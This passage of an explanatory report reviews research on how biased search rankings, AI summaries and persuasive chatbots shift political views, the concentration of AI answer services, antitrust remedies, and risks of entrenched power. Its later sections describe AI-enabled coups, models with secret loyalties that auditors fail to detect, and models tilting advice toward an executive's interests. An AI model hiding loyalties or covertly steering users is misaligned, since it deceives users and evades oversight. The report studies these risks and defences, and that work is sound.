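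Another experiment in Epstein's testimony shows that trust in the ranking matters too. The researchers first had people search for simple facts. In one group the correct answer always came first, and in the other it was never in the top two results. When both groups then used a biased ranking about political candidates, support for the favoured candidate rose by 34.6% in the first group and 17.1% in the second. This result fits either explanation, because people who have learned to look further down the page will also read more results that favour the other candidate.

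Biased rankings may shift opinions because people mostly read the top results, or because they give extra weight to the first one. This distinction matters less to a gatekeeper than to psychologists, since an operator that can put one side's pages at the top can control what most people read either way. It matters more for the remedy. If exposure is the cause, representing both sides on the first page and giving people reasons to read beyond the top few results should counter much of the effect.

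### Epstein's claims about real elections

Epstein told the Senate that Google had shifted more than 2.6 million votes to Hillary Clinton in 2016. He also predicted that, without a system to monitor it, Google could shift between 6.4 and 25.5 million votes in the 2024 presidential election. The experiments alone cannot support these claims. They show that strongly one-sided results can change what many people say about an unfamiliar choice a few minutes later. To support his vote estimates, Epstein would also need to show that Google's results favoured one candidate, that undecided voters read them, and that the effect lasted until those people voted.

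His group has worked on the first of these steps. In 2022 it saved more than 2.5 million search results, suggestions and other items from the computers of 2,742 voters in ten states. These records can show which sources people saw, but any estimate of how many votes shifted still depends on applying an effect measured in the laboratory to real campaigns. Other audits of Google, including one that Robertson later led, have reached different conclusions about which side its results favour.

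Epstein's claim about other countries has grown in a similar way. The 2015 paper noted that nearly 25% of national elections are won by margins under 3%, and said that biased rankings "could conceivably" affect a substantial number of them. In an essay for ProMarket, Epstein wrote that Google "has likely been determining the outcomes" of upwards of 25% of the world's national elections. The paper's 25% figure is the share of elections that are close, and nothing in the experiments supports the claim that Google decided them.

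### Putting one answer above the links

Researchers tested a simple kind of written answer before language models became common. In *The Answer Bot Effect (ABE)*, Epstein, Lee and colleagues (2022) added a scripted answer box to Kadoodle and used the same Australian candidates. One version of the box began with the sentence "Julia Gillard is the better candidate".

| What participants saw | Rise in support for the favoured candidate |
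|---|---|
| Biased links, no box | 44.1% |
| Biased links and a box with the same bias | 48.7% |
| Balanced links and a biased box | 38.6% |
| One biased answer from a simulated voice assistant | 43.8% |
| Six biased answers from the voice assistant | 65.8% |

Adding a box with a few biased sentences above biased links made no significant difference, but adding it above balanced links raised support nearly as much as a biased ranking had. If this holds more widely, an operator could raise support without biasing the ranking.

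One reason for caution is that the box on its own changed votes without significantly changing how much people liked or trusted the candidates. Participants who knew nothing about either candidate may have repeated the only recommendation they had when the researchers made them choose. Votes also shifted much less among people who noticed the bias in the box than among those who did not (12.5% against 44.4%), the opposite of the pattern for biased links. A blunt recommendation may be easier to reject once someone has noticed its bias.

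The voice assistant experiment used a different election. The assistant gave the two groups nearly identical answers, except that Epstein and colleagues had swapped the candidates' names, so at least one version of each answer must have been false. The experiment measured how people respond to false information about candidates they don't know, which is more extreme than a search company choosing which true facts to mention.

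### AI summaries that leave out one side

A later experiment, *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (Xu, Dash and colleagues, 2025), tested selective summaries of real health information. The researchers, a different team from the Xu and colleagues who counted AI Overviews, showed 2,004 Americans a mock results page about raw milk, fluoride in drinking water, artificial sweeteners or genetically modified food. Every page contained four results about benefits, four about harms and four neutral ones, in random order. Some pages also had a 100-word summary by GPT-4o, which the researchers had told to mention only the benefits or only the harms.

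Everything in the summaries was also in the results, so any effect came from what the model selected and how it worded it. On a six-point scale, a summary of benefits made attitudes 0.38 points more favourable, and a summary of harms made them 0.40 points less favourable. Both shifts are about a quarter of a standard deviation, which means the average person who saw a summary would be more favourable, or more hostile, than about 60% of the people who did not.

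Only the summaries of harms significantly changed what people intended to do and which policies they supported. The difference between the two kinds of summary was not significant, however, so this result is not evidence that summaries of harms are more persuasive. Summaries at the top of the page moved attitudes more than those in the middle, but position did not significantly affect intentions or policy views.

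Participants in Xu and colleagues' experiment could not click on any of the results. On a real page, some would open a link and find the missing side, but people rarely click on the sources in AI Overviews, so this restriction may not have exaggerated the effect by much. Participants also answered immediately, so the experiment can't show whether the shift would have lasted until the next day. The summaries were also more one-sided than most real ones. The experiment is evidence that an operator could move opinion this way, but it doesn't show whether current summaries do.

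*AI-Supported Information Seeking* (2026) applied the idea to ranked-choice voting, in which voters rank candidates in order of preference. The researchers gave people AI search answers that argued for or against the system, in either a neutral or a highly flattering tone. The bias strongly affected attitudes, and flattery had a smaller effect of its own. Both effects were weaker among people who had already heard of the system. All four groups received biased answers, so the experiment can compare the two sides but can't measure how much either one changed people's attitudes from what they would otherwise have been.

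The two studies found different effects of trust. Xu and colleagues found that several effects were stronger among people who trusted AI more. In the ranked-choice experiment, however, prior trust in AI made people less susceptible to biased content, while a belief that machines are objective made them more susceptible. Trust may mean different things in the two surveys. Someone who uses AI often might rate it as trustworthy in general but know when to doubt it.

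### Chatbots that argue back

Unlike a ranking or a summary, a chatbot can respond to a person's own reasons. Two large studies published in December 2025 tested how persuasive such conversations are. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, published in Nature, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues instructed AI models to argue for one of the leading candidates in the American, Canadian and Polish elections of 2024 and 2025. A model arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, and one arguing for Trump moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards him. In Canada and Poland, voters who opposed the model's candidate shifted by about 10 points.

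The larger of the American shifts was much smaller than the figures in the 2015 paper, but it was roughly four times the effect measured for video advertisements in earlier presidential elections. These participants also knew the candidates extremely well and mostly opposed the one the model promoted, so they should have been among the hardest people to persuade. The models persuaded people mainly by offering factual claims and evidence, some of which were wrong. When the researchers stopped a model from using facts, it became far less persuasive.

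*The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence*, by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues in Science, reports experiments with nearly 77,000 people in Britain, 19 models and 707 political issues. Models became up to 51% more persuasive when trained specifically to persuade, and up to 27% more persuasive when given different instructions. These methods also tended to make their claims less accurate. A conversation changed people's views 41% to 52% more than a single written message did, depending on the model, which suggests that a chatbot could influence people more than a fixed text such as an AI Overview. However, the comparison applies to people who stay in the conversation, and the researchers paid participants to do so.

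Telling people that a chatbot is politically biased weakens its influence. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026), DiGiuseppe and Robison had about 2,100 Americans discuss a mistaken belief about economic policy with ChatGPT. Those who first read a short message saying the model was biased against their party were persuaded 28% less and argued back more.

The 2017 search alerts reduced persuasion even more, but the bias they described was real. In the ChatGPT experiment, the warning made people more resistant to having a mistake corrected. A politician who calls a chatbot partisan can therefore make supporters more resistant to manipulation or to accurate information, and the label doesn't help them tell which they are resisting.

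### How chatbots compare with search in ordinary use

These experiments all introduced a bias deliberately. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, instead tested the use of chatbots and search engines for ordinary research. In the trials described in its paper *Do chatbots inform or misinform voters?*, 2,858 people in Britain used either a chatbot or a search engine to research two of four subjects: immigration, climate change, criminal justice and vaccines. Before and afterwards, they rated how far they agreed with true and false statements.

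People came to believe more of the true statements and fewer of the false ones, by almost exactly the same amount with a chatbot as with a search engine, even when the researchers instructed the chatbots to be more persuasive. Many people already use chatbots to look for information relevant to their vote. In the institute's survey around the 2024 general election, 32% of chatbot users, or 13% of eligible voters, said they had done so.

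This is good evidence against the fear that switching from search to chatbots leaves voters badly misinformed. It is weaker evidence about political control, because the trials measured factual beliefs, not whom people would vote for. A chatbot could give accurate facts about immigration but mention only the ones that suit its owner. The institute's result is also somewhat at odds with the Science study, in which models that persuaded better tended to be less accurate. This may be because the extra errors concerned claims that the institute's questions did not cover.

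### Why the numbers cannot be ranked

It is tempting to line these results up and declare one channel the most dangerous. The researchers measured different things, however.

| Experiment | People tested | Compared with | Result as reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biased ranking, United States, 2015 | Americans choosing between Australian politicians | Their own votes before the search | 37.1% more supporters |
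| Biased ranking, India, 2015 | Voters during a real election | Their own votes before the search | 10.6% more supporters |
| Epstein and colleagues, box above balanced links | Americans choosing between Australian politicians | Their own votes before the search | 38.6% more supporters |
| Xu and colleagues, one-sided summary | American adults on health topics | People who saw no summary | About 0.25 standard deviations |
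| Lin and colleagues, chatbot for Harris | Likely Trump voters | A randomly assigned comparison group | 3.9 points on a 100-point scale |

Converting the results to a common unit is only of limited help in comparing them. When votes split about evenly, a single vote has a standard deviation of 0.5, so the shift of 18.6 percentage points in the American ranking experiment is about 0.37 standard deviations. The Indian shift, averaged over the three candidates, is about 0.08. Xu and colleagues' result for AI summaries falls between the two. A biased ranking can therefore look stronger or weaker than an AI summary, depending on whether people already knew the candidates. On this evidence, prior knowledge matters more than whether people see a ranking or a summary.

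The experiments also differ in how much biased material people saw and how strongly it was meant to persuade them. Participants in the American online experiment spent about five minutes with one-sided links, while Xu and colleagues' summaries were 100 words long. The chatbots in the Nature study had instructions to persuade people, whereas search results contain pages that other people wrote, often for other purposes.

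A proper comparison would randomly assign people to different versions of the same task. One group would get balanced links, a second a biased ranking, a third a balanced AI answer and a fourth a biased one, all drawn from the same set of pages. A fifth could talk with a biased chatbot. The question should be one people know something about, and they should be free to click, ask again or stop. The researchers would need to record what each person read, ask about facts as well as opinions, and contact everyone again a few weeks later.

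Such a test would have to be large. At the usual 80% chance of detection and 5% risk of a false alarm, a difference of *d* standard deviations requires groups of about

$$n = \frac{2\,(1.96 + 0.84)^2}{d^2}$$

people. For a difference of 0.1 between a biased ranking and a biased answer, that is about 1,570 people per group, or nearly 8,000 for all five. This is well within reach, since the Science study had almost ten times as many.

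The harder problem is making the biases equally strong. A ranking that puts every opposing page at the bottom and an answer that leaves out every opposing argument may not be equally biased. One solution is to vary the strength of the bias in both and compare their effects at the levels where the same share of users notices it. That would measure how far an operator could shift opinion through each channel before people became suspicious.

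## Whether AI answers concentrate control over information

The effect of a biased chatbot on a country depends on how many people use it, how much it influences each of them, and who controls the systems involved. A company can run the service people type into, the web index behind it, the model that writes the answer, or the phone or browser that makes one service the default. Some companies are strong in one of these layers and weak in the others, so chatbot market shares measure only part of their control over information.

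### Market shares and what counts as the market

Economists often measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), which adds up the squares of the companies' market shares:

$$HHI = \sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i^2$$

Here *s*ᵢ is the percentage share of company *i*, and *n* is the number of companies. A monopoly scores 10,000, and a market split equally among ten companies scores 1,000. Under American merger guidelines, a market that scores above 1,800 is highly concentrated.

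Google received nearly 90% of American search queries in 2020 and Microsoft's Bing 6%, according to the US Department of Justice's *Final Response Brief and Opening Brief on Cross-Appeal* (2026). Market concentration can be measured by adding the squares of companies' percentage shares, which gives 90² + 6² = 8,136 for search if the small engines that shared the rest are ignored. The US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025) gives OpenAI's own estimates of chatbot shares in the American market in December 2024. ChatGPT had about 85%, Gemini 7% and Anthropic's Claude 3%, while Perplexity and Microsoft's Copilot had the rest. If those two had 2.5% each, the total for chatbots is 7,296. By this measure, the chatbot market was almost as concentrated as search, but its largest company was OpenAI rather than Google.

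The table below illustrates how the index behaves. It does not measure the market in late 2026, because both sets of shares are old and the chatbot market changes quickly. The table combines the shares of the services each company owns. For example, if chatbots handle a fraction *c* of all queries, Google's share is 90(1 − *c*) + 7*c*.

| Market | Google's share | OpenAI's share | HHI |
|---|---|---|---|
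| Search engines only | 90% | 0% | 8,136 |
| Chatbots only | 7% | 85% | 7,296 |
| Both, if chatbots handle 10% of queries | 82% | 8.5% | 6,779 |
| Both, if chatbots handle 30% | 65% | 25.5% | 4,914 |
| Both, if chatbots handle 50% | 48.5% | 42.5% | 4,180 |
| AI answers only, including AI Overviews | 63% | 34% | 5,115 |

The combined index falls as ChatGPT takes queries from Google, and it is lowest when chatbots handle about half the queries. After that it would rise again, because ChatGPT would be taking over Google's dominant position. Even the lowest figure in the table is more than twice the threshold for a highly concentrated market.

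The last row assumes that chatbots handle a fifth of queries and that Google shows an AI Overview on 42% of its searches, the rate Agarwal and Sen measured. On those assumptions Google supplies most AI answers, even though few people use Gemini. A regulator who looked only at chatbots would worry about OpenAI rather than Google.

Witnesses from both companies told the court that search engines and chatbots are like overlapping circles in a Venn diagram. People use both to answer factual questions, but only chatbots to write essays and code. The overlap is the part that matters for control of information, so the combined market is the most useful of these definitions. It is also the hardest to measure, because it requires working out which of the billions of prompts are requests for information.

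### Who supplies the index and the model

A chatbot needs a search system to answer questions about recent events, and building one is expensive. The court's 2025 findings describe how the main services were put together, though these arrangements may have changed since.

| Chatbot | Search behind it | Model | Where people find it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | Google | Google's | Preloaded on some Android phones |
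| Copilot | Bing | OpenAI's and others | Microsoft's browser and search engine |
| Meta AI | Google, under a partnership | Meta's | Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp |
| ChatGPT | Outside suppliers, with its own index under construction | OpenAI's | Its own app; also Apple devices |
| Perplexity | Does its own ranking | Adapted from models such as Meta's and DeepSeek's | Its own app and browser |

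OpenAI asked Google for search results, but Google declined. OpenAI then started building an index because other suppliers' results had quality problems. Google sells search-based answers to some outside customers, but gives them only information drawn from the results, not the ranked list. Gemini also gets parts of Google's Knowledge Graph, a database of facts, that outside customers do not get. The owner of an index can therefore decide which rival chatbots may use it and how well they work.

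People have fewer independent views of the web to choose from than there are chatbot brands. If Google delisted a news site, Gemini would probably stop finding it, and so might any other chatbot that relied on Google's search. ChatGPT is a partial exception, since nearly all the pages it retrieved in Chen and Koudas's study of home internet questions were missing from Google's top 50 results.

The market for models was much less concentrated. One expert told the court that newcomers such as DeepSeek and Grok had reached the top ten for performance within about six months. OpenAI had just raised $40 billion, while investors had treated search as a "no fly zone" for years. Google's witnesses had an interest in describing fierce competition, but OpenAI's witness agreed with them. Companies such as Meta and DeepSeek also publish their models' weights, which is how Perplexity could offer a chatbot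 without training a model from scratch. The weights don't include a web index, so a small company that downloads a model still needs a source of search results.

### How Google kept the default position

The Justice Department and 11 states sued Google in October 2020, and in August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta ruled that it had illegally maintained its monopoly. Google was paying Apple, Mozilla, phone makers and others over $26 billion a year under long-term agreements to be the exclusive default search engine on their browsers and devices. Users could change the default, but the court found that preloaded defaults were the most efficient way for search engines to reach them.

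The US Department of Justice describes a loop in which a search engine with more queries learns more about what people look for and click on. The engine uses this data to decide which sites to crawl and how to rank them, and better results bring in more users and advertising money. That money buys more default positions, which bring more queries. Google's agreements closed about half the search market to its rivals for years at a time, so those rivals could not get the data they needed to improve.

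Google's share of American search queries rose from 80% in 2009 to nearly 90% in 2020, when its share on mobile devices was nearly 95%. Bing had 6% of queries overall but only 1.3% on mobile. This may be partly because Microsoft can promote Bing on Windows computers but has no popular phone.

Google says it won "fair and square". In MediaPost's *Google Petitions Appeals Court To Scrap Search Monopoly Verdict*, the company says Apple and Mozilla chose it because it gave their users the best experience and earned them the most advertising revenue. That may well be true, but if Google's contracts kept data away from every other engine, they were partly responsible for its better quality. Nobody can observe how good Bing would have become with ten years of iPhone searches.

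### What generative AI changed in the American case

No witness at the trial on whether Google had broken the law called generative AI a near-term threat to search engines, but the first witness at the later hearing on remedies did. By then Judge Mehta was trying both to revive competition in search and to stop Google's dominance from spreading to chatbots. His order will last six years, though he wrote in September 2025 that chatbots were not yet close to replacing search engines and complained that the case required the court to "gaze into a crystal ball".

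| What the government asked for | What the judge decided |
|---|---|
| An end to exclusive deals | Granted for Google Search, Chrome, Google Assistant and the Gemini app |
| An end to payments for placement | Refused, because partners and consumers could suffer badly |
| The sale of Chrome, and possibly of Android | Refused, because Google had not used them to impose the illegal restraints |
| Search data for rivals | Granted for some index and user data, but not advertising data |
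| Search results for rivals to show | Granted, largely on ordinary commercial terms |
| Screens on which users choose a search engine | Refused |
| More choice for publishers over Google's use of their content | Refused as unrelated to the violation |
| A ban on self-preferencing | Refused for lack of any legal or factual basis |

Generative AI led the court to broaden its remedies against Google. Google can no longer stop a phone maker from installing ChatGPT alongside Gemini, even though Gemini was not part of the original wrongdoing. AI companies that plan to compete with search engines can also qualify for the search data Google must share.

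The most important gap is Judge Mehta's refusal to ban payments for default placement. He recognised that distributors have reason to stay with Google as long as it can pay them more than anyone else. State officials argue in Law360's *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default* that Google remains "free to buy tomorrow's defaults with the fruits of yesterday's anticompetitive conduct". But the judge also found that losing the money would cripple some of Google's partners, so a ban meant to weaken a gatekeeper could leave people with fewer browsers to choose from.

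The remedies took effect on 3 February 2026. By May, Google did not yet have to share any data because a supervising committee had not settled the licence terms, the privacy safeguards or who counted as a competitor, according to MacRumors' *Google Appeals Antitrust Ruling, Says Apple Chose Its Search Engine* (2026). Google has since told the trial court that the government's demands go beyond what the judge intended (Law360, *Google Says DOJ Overreaching With Proposed Antitrust Fixes*).

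Both sides have appealed. Google wants the monopoly ruling overturned, and the government wants the payment ban imposed. The Justice Department filed its final brief on 21 October 2026. Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal* reports that the two sides jointly asked for a hearing as early as 9 December, more than six years after the case began.

### The European orders on search data and Android

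The EU's Digital Markets Act already requires Google to share search data and open Android to rivals. The European Commission's *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android* (2026) announced two binding orders on 16 July that specify how Google must comply.

Google had offered a dataset for sale to rival search engines since March 2024, but almost none bought it. *Google loses fight to strip 90%+ of unique queries* (Rijo, 2026) describes why. Google included a query only if at least 30 signed-in users worldwide had typed exactly the same words in the previous 13 months, which removed over 90% of distinct queries. The data were also four and a half months old on average and were not available to chatbots.

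Under the new order, Google must share what people searched for, which results it showed them and in what order, and what they clicked. Google can charge roughly what the sharing costs. The European Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings* sets out the conditions. A chatbot qualifies if it offers web search, has at least 50,000 monthly users in the EU and passes an independent audit. It must also have offered search there for two years or, if newer, have raised more than €50 million. The chatbot may use the data to improve its search, but not to train a general-purpose model or copy Google's results wholesale. Sharing should start in January 2027, though Google has appealed.

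The privacy rules limit what rivals will learn. Google must remove queries that contain rare terms such as full names, and must place every user in a group of at least 1,000 people with the same location, language and type of device. These protections are sensible, but they will probably remove searches for obscure local candidates. Rivals will get the most help with subjects that already have plenty of information about them.

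The second order concerns phones. About 60% of EU users have an Android device, and rival assistants on those devices cannot do everything that Gemini can. According to BTW Media, Google must open 11 functions to these rivals, including voice activation and actions inside other apps, with most changes due by 1 August 2027. Wolters Kluwer's legal analysis *Keeping the Gate* (2026) finds that the final order is softer than the Commission's draft and that five of the features are now open only to assistants that pass a certification scheme run by Google. Google will therefore have some say over which competitors can match Gemini on Android phones.

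If both orders work, Europeans will have more assistants to choose from, and those assistants will use better search. Neither order affects what an assistant puts in its answers.

### More companies, each with more say

Readers of a results page can see that sources disagree, while an AI answer gives them a single text. AI answers could also weaken the publishers they draw on, since AI Overviews already deprive websites of many of their visits. If newspapers close as a result, every chatbot will have fewer independent accounts to work from. Google is the only company with a strong position in all four layers.

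The main argument against the view that AI answers concentrate control is that people now have alternatives to Google. ChatGPT had over 100 million daily users by the end of 2024, while no rival search engine had taken significant market share from Google in over a decade. Users can also ask an AI service for the opposing case or for a source, which they could never do with a search ranking. They can put the same question to a second service in a few seconds, or run a downloaded model themselves.

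New competitors limit an AI service's control over information more than follow-up questions, which don't help someone who doesn't know that a fact is missing. Comparing services is more useful, at least when their biases differ, though most people will not bother to do it. In Convovo's election test, a voter who asked both Grok and GPT would usually have received two different recommendations, which would have been a good reason to distrust both.

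AI answers have weakened Google's control over where people ask questions, but they have given every company that provides them more control over what its users read. When a search engine with 90% of the market ranked pages in a biased way, it affected almost everybody, but users could still find the other side's pages. A biased answer from a company with 40% of the market reaches fewer people, but it can leave out the other side completely. The effect on a whole country depends on whether the companies lean in different directions, since five companies that lean the same way are little better than one.

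### Pages written for chatbots to find

Different companies' AI answers can have the same slant without any agreement between the companies, because their models draw on many of the same pages. An outsider who gets a claim onto pages that several services retrieve can therefore influence all of those services without controlling any of them.

The best-known suspected attempt to influence AI answers is the Pravda network, a large group of websites republishing pro-Kremlin material in many languages. The sites attract few human readers, so researchers suspect that their operators publish for the software that collects text for AI models. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, reported in March 2025 that ten leading chatbots repeated the network's false claims in about a third of its tests. Later that year, Alyukov and colleagues found such claims in only about 5% of the answers they collected,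 and concluded that chatbots mostly turned to these sites when little reliable material existed. NewsGuard asked specifically about stories the network was spreading, which would produce a higher figure than ordinary questions.

In *VoteGEO-Bench*, a benchmark released in October, Zhang and Xiao (2026) studied a more ordinary form of influence. They first looked at which sources four AI services had cited in voting advice before Japan's general election of February 2026. News outlets supplied 46% to 61% of the citations, depending on the service. Self-published pages, such as parties' own websites, supplied 25% to 44%, and independent institutions, such as government agencies, no more than 3%. Japanese parties therefore wrote a good part of what the services cited. Self-published pages made up only 5% of a set of Google results about the 2024 American election, but the two sets differ in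 country, language and type of question, so the gap doesn't show that chatbots rely on parties more than search engines do.

Zhang and Xiao then tested what a party could gain by having one page rewritten in its favour. They gave three small models the same collection of pages with and without the change. The most effective kind of rewriting raised the share of answers that mentioned a minor Japanese party from 28.6% to 32.7%. The gain was under one percentage point for the Democrats in the United States, whom 86% of answers already mentioned.

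These gains are modest, and the test skipped the hardest step, getting a live service to retrieve the page. It also counted hostile mentions. But a real campaign could change hundreds of pages. It would probably do best with an established website, because the cited pages changed faster than the cited websites. In the Japanese data, 3% to 9% of the pages cited on a typical policy issue appeared on all seven days, compared with 14% to 22% of the websites.

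What users disclose about themselves can affect an AI answer more than any single page does. When Zhang and Xiao described the user to GPT-4o mini as a Democrat instead of a Republican, the Democrats' share of the text about parties rose by 11.6 percentage points. When the user was described as a Democrat, the researchers' best rewriting strategy added 2.2 points.

### Why five models recommended the Communists

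The Japanese citations that Zhang and Xiao analysed came from *Why Do AI Models Tell Left-Wing Voters to Support the Communist Party?* (Miyazaki and Hall, 2026), which documents the clearest case so far of competing services leaning the same way. In the last week of the campaign, Miyazaki and Hall asked five models from OpenAI, Google and xAI which of 11 parties to vote for. The 36,300 prompts described invented voters by sex, region and type of area, and most added the voter's opinion on one of 12 issues.

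When the prompt contained no opinion, the models rarely recommended the Japanese Communist Party (0% to 7% of the time). When the prompt said the voter opposed amending Japan's pacifist constitution, the party's share rose by 37 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. Other left-wing opinions had similar effects. Yet on every issue where the Communists took a left-wing position, at least one other party shared it, most often the Social Democrats. A left-wing voter who compared all five models would often have received the same recommendation from each.

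Miyazaki and Hall trace this to which websites the models could read. The Japanese Communist Party keeps its whole site open, including its newspaper, *Akahata*, while major Japanese news outlets block AI companies' crawlers. The party's site was among the most cited, and models sometimes classified its pages as news. This mistake is understandable for *Akahata*, which looks like any other newspaper.

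The pattern persists when the models can't search the web, so open access is not the whole explanation. After the election, the researchers repeated the test on newer models with search on and off. The figures below show how much a left-wing opinion raised the Communists' share of recommendations.

| Model | With web search | Without web search |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 56 points | 60 points |
| Grok 4.20 | 46 points | 40 points |
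| Claude Opus 4.6 | 43 points | 42 points |

Without search, a fourth new model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, refused nearly every question. Among the models from the original study, the effect persisted without search for GPT-4o mini and Grok 4.1 but became much weaker for GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The effect therefore seems to depend a good deal on retrieval for some models and hardly at all for others.

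The citations do not fit the explanation well either. Grok relied on national newspapers more than any other model did, but also showed the largest swings towards the Communists. Letting it search posts on X as well as the web changed no party's share by more than two points, even though X then became its most-cited site.

The result on China is even harder to explain by what the models retrieved. The Communist Party said in a newspaper survey that it neither agreed nor disagreed with strengthening relations with China, while two other parties clearly agreed. GPT-5 Mini nevertheless became 60 points more likely to recommend the Communists to voters who wanted closer ties. The party's name may have influenced the recommendation.

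The models probably learned in training to associate left-wing positions with the Communists. Open access could still have contributed then, if crawlers collected years of *Akahata* and much less of its commercial rivals. Outsiders cannot check this without the training data. They could test the retrieval explanation properly by giving a model the same search results with the party's pages removed, and then with full newspaper articles added.

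Miyazaki and Hall warn that newspapers blocking AI services may be giving influence to parties whose websites stay open. The concern is reasonable for models like GPT-5 Mini, which changed its recommendations substantially when it lost web access. For models like Claude Opus 4.6, better access to newspapers might improve the citations without changing the advice.

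## Whether control of information access could entrench political power

A party that loses votes because of a slanted chatbot can campaign again at the next election. Some researchers fear a more lasting harm, in which control of AI answers helps a small group take power, or keep it when voters would otherwise have removed them. The argument has four premises:

1. Most people rely on a few AI systems to learn about politics.
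2. Whoever controls those systems can steer the answers without most people noticing.
3. The steering changes what enough people believe or do to decide who holds power.
4. People then lose the means to discover the steering and remove those who benefit from it, such as independent news, rival services and fair elections.

If the first three premises are true, control of information could swing an election, but the result would last only if the fourth is true as well. The conclusion depends on all four, so it is less certain than any single premise. Someone who gave each premise a 50% chance, assuming the earlier ones were true, would give the whole argument about a 6% chance. Published versions of the argument differ in which premises they rely on.

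### From digital gerrymandering to AI-enabled coups

An early version of this concern was about social networks and search engines. On the day of the 2010 American midterm elections, Facebook showed tens of millions of users a reminder to vote, with photographs of friends who had already voted. Political scientists compared the results with voting records and estimated that the reminder had produced about 340,000 extra votes. In *Facebook Could Decide an Election Without Anyone Ever Finding Out* (The New Republic, 2014), the legal scholar Jonathan Zittrain asked what would happen if Facebook's founder, Mark Zuckerberg, withheld such a reminder from people likely to vote against his favourite candidate. Zittrain called this "digital gerrymandering", his term for a service distributing information to suit its own ideological agenda.

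Users might leave a company that put propaganda on its home page. But feeds and search results have "no baseline", as Zittrain put it, so users can't tell when a company has altered them. If a company showed a voting reminder only to some users, the others would not know that it existed. Selective reminders also work without changing anyone's opinion, so evidence that voters are hard to persuade does not show that they would fail. A chatbot could do something similar by mentioning a registration deadline only to some users.

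Zittrain thought a law against this would conflict with American free-speech rights. He preferred that companies volunteer to become "information fiduciaries", with duties to their users like those doctors and lawyers have to patients and clients. They would promise not to personalise results for their own ideological ends, and would let people see unpersonalised results. Comparing the two sets of results would reveal a reminder sent only to one side, but not a bias that applied to everybody.

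*AI-Enabled Coups* (Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, 2025) focuses less on voters than on the soldiers, officials and technicians whose cooperation anyone seizing power needs today. If enough of them refuse, the attempt can fail. AI systems that could do their jobs would remove this obstacle. The paper describes three dangers: AI workers that obey only an institution's leader, AI systems with secret loyalties, and a small group's exclusive access to the most capable systems. A coup of this kind could succeed even if the whole population knew what was happening, so it hardly depends on the third premise.

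*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how political power could become entrenched without anyone planning it. Governments look after their citizens partly because they need them to work, pay taxes and serve in the army. States that rely on oil revenue need their citizens less and can more easily ignore them. If AI did most of the work and much of the policing, other governments would be in a similar position. People would also get much of their news and analysis from AI systems, and governments could use AI to influence culture, which might make it harder for citizens to organise resistance.

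Kulveit and colleagues also warn that a government that regulates AI to protect people from harmful content gains power over how those people understand the world. The US government's rules on "woke" AI are a mild example, because they have officials judge whether a model is neutral about the president they work for.

The comparison with oil states supports only part of this argument. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, so institutions can outlast the conditions that helped create them. Politicians also court pensioners because they vote, even though they have stopped working and don't serve in the army. *Gradual Disempowerment* would presumably answer that pensioners' votes count only because other people, whom the state needs, keep the system running. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, identifies another assumption they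 share, that progress in AI will continue without interruption.

### Hidden loyalties

The second premise requires steering that stays hidden. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* (Kwon et al., 2026) defines a secretly loyal model as one that advances a particular actor's interests without its users, operators or auditors being told. That actor could be a foreign government or an executive at the company that built the model. Kwon and colleagues consider open favouritism less worrying because regulators, customers and the press can respond to it.

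Their example from a real product is Grok 4's tendency to look up Musk's opinions. The example is imperfect because users soon discovered this behavior and xAI said it was unintended. *A research agenda for secret loyalties*, their summary of the paper, limits the definition to loyalties that someone instilled on purpose, which would exclude Grok if xAI's account is right.

A model's loyalty can be narrow, affecting it only in specific circumstances, or broad, so that the model looks for opportunities to act on it in every conversation. Researchers have already trained narrow loyalties into downloadable models, and auditors who could only question the models did not reliably detect those loyalties. It is an open question whether current methods can produce broad ones. But political steering might not require a broad loyalty, because a fairly narrow one would be enough to make a model soften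 its answers whenever a user mentioned a particular politician.

A model may also favour someone without being trained to. *Loyalty Capture* (2026) describes 5,757 trials in which eight leading models recommended investments for a fictional company. The models tilted their advice towards the personal interests of the chief executive they reported to, although nobody had instructed them to. A government department that installed such a model might get advice that suited the minister. The trials covered only one business decision, which is very different from political advice, but the result suggests that an AI system could favour a powerful person even if that person had not tampered with it.

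In *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs*, Banerjee (2026) considers hidden loyalties a serious risk, but one that is easier to defend against than AI systems that develop harmful goals of their own. Someone has to give the order to instil a loyalty, and that order may leave a record. Catching the culprit also makes it much harder for them to try again. The list of likely beneficiaries is short, with perhaps 25 leading politicians and executives at the top and 500 to 2,000 company insiders below them.

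Testing a model for favouritism towards 25 people is quite practical. Detecting a 60–40 lean where a neutral model would split evenly takes about 194 answers, so 25 such tests would need about 4,850. With a 5% risk of a false alarm in each test, the tests would probably also flag one or two people the model doesn't favour, and the testers would have to repeat those tests. The tests could still miss a loyalty that appeared only in rare circumstances.

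Banerjee's other main defence is to have models from different companies check one another, because the same culprit is unlikely to have tampered with all of them. This should work well for computer code, where a disagreement usually means that one model has made a mistake. It is less useful for politics. Grok and GPT recommended opposite parties to American voters, with no evidence that anyone had tampered with them, and five models all favoured the Japanese Communists. The defence also fails if one company gets so far ahead that no other company's model can check its work, which Banerjee thinks more likely than not.

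### Censorship by friction

Experience with censorship shows that the second premise requires little secrecy. In *Testimony before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission*, Roberts (2017) divides China's methods into fear, friction and flooding. Fear means punishing people for what they publish, and the government uses it mainly against journalists, activists and others with large audiences. Friction makes information slower or more expensive to reach, but still obtainable. Flooding buries information under distracting material, such as the roughly 448 million social media posts a year that Roberts and two coauthors attributed to government workers.

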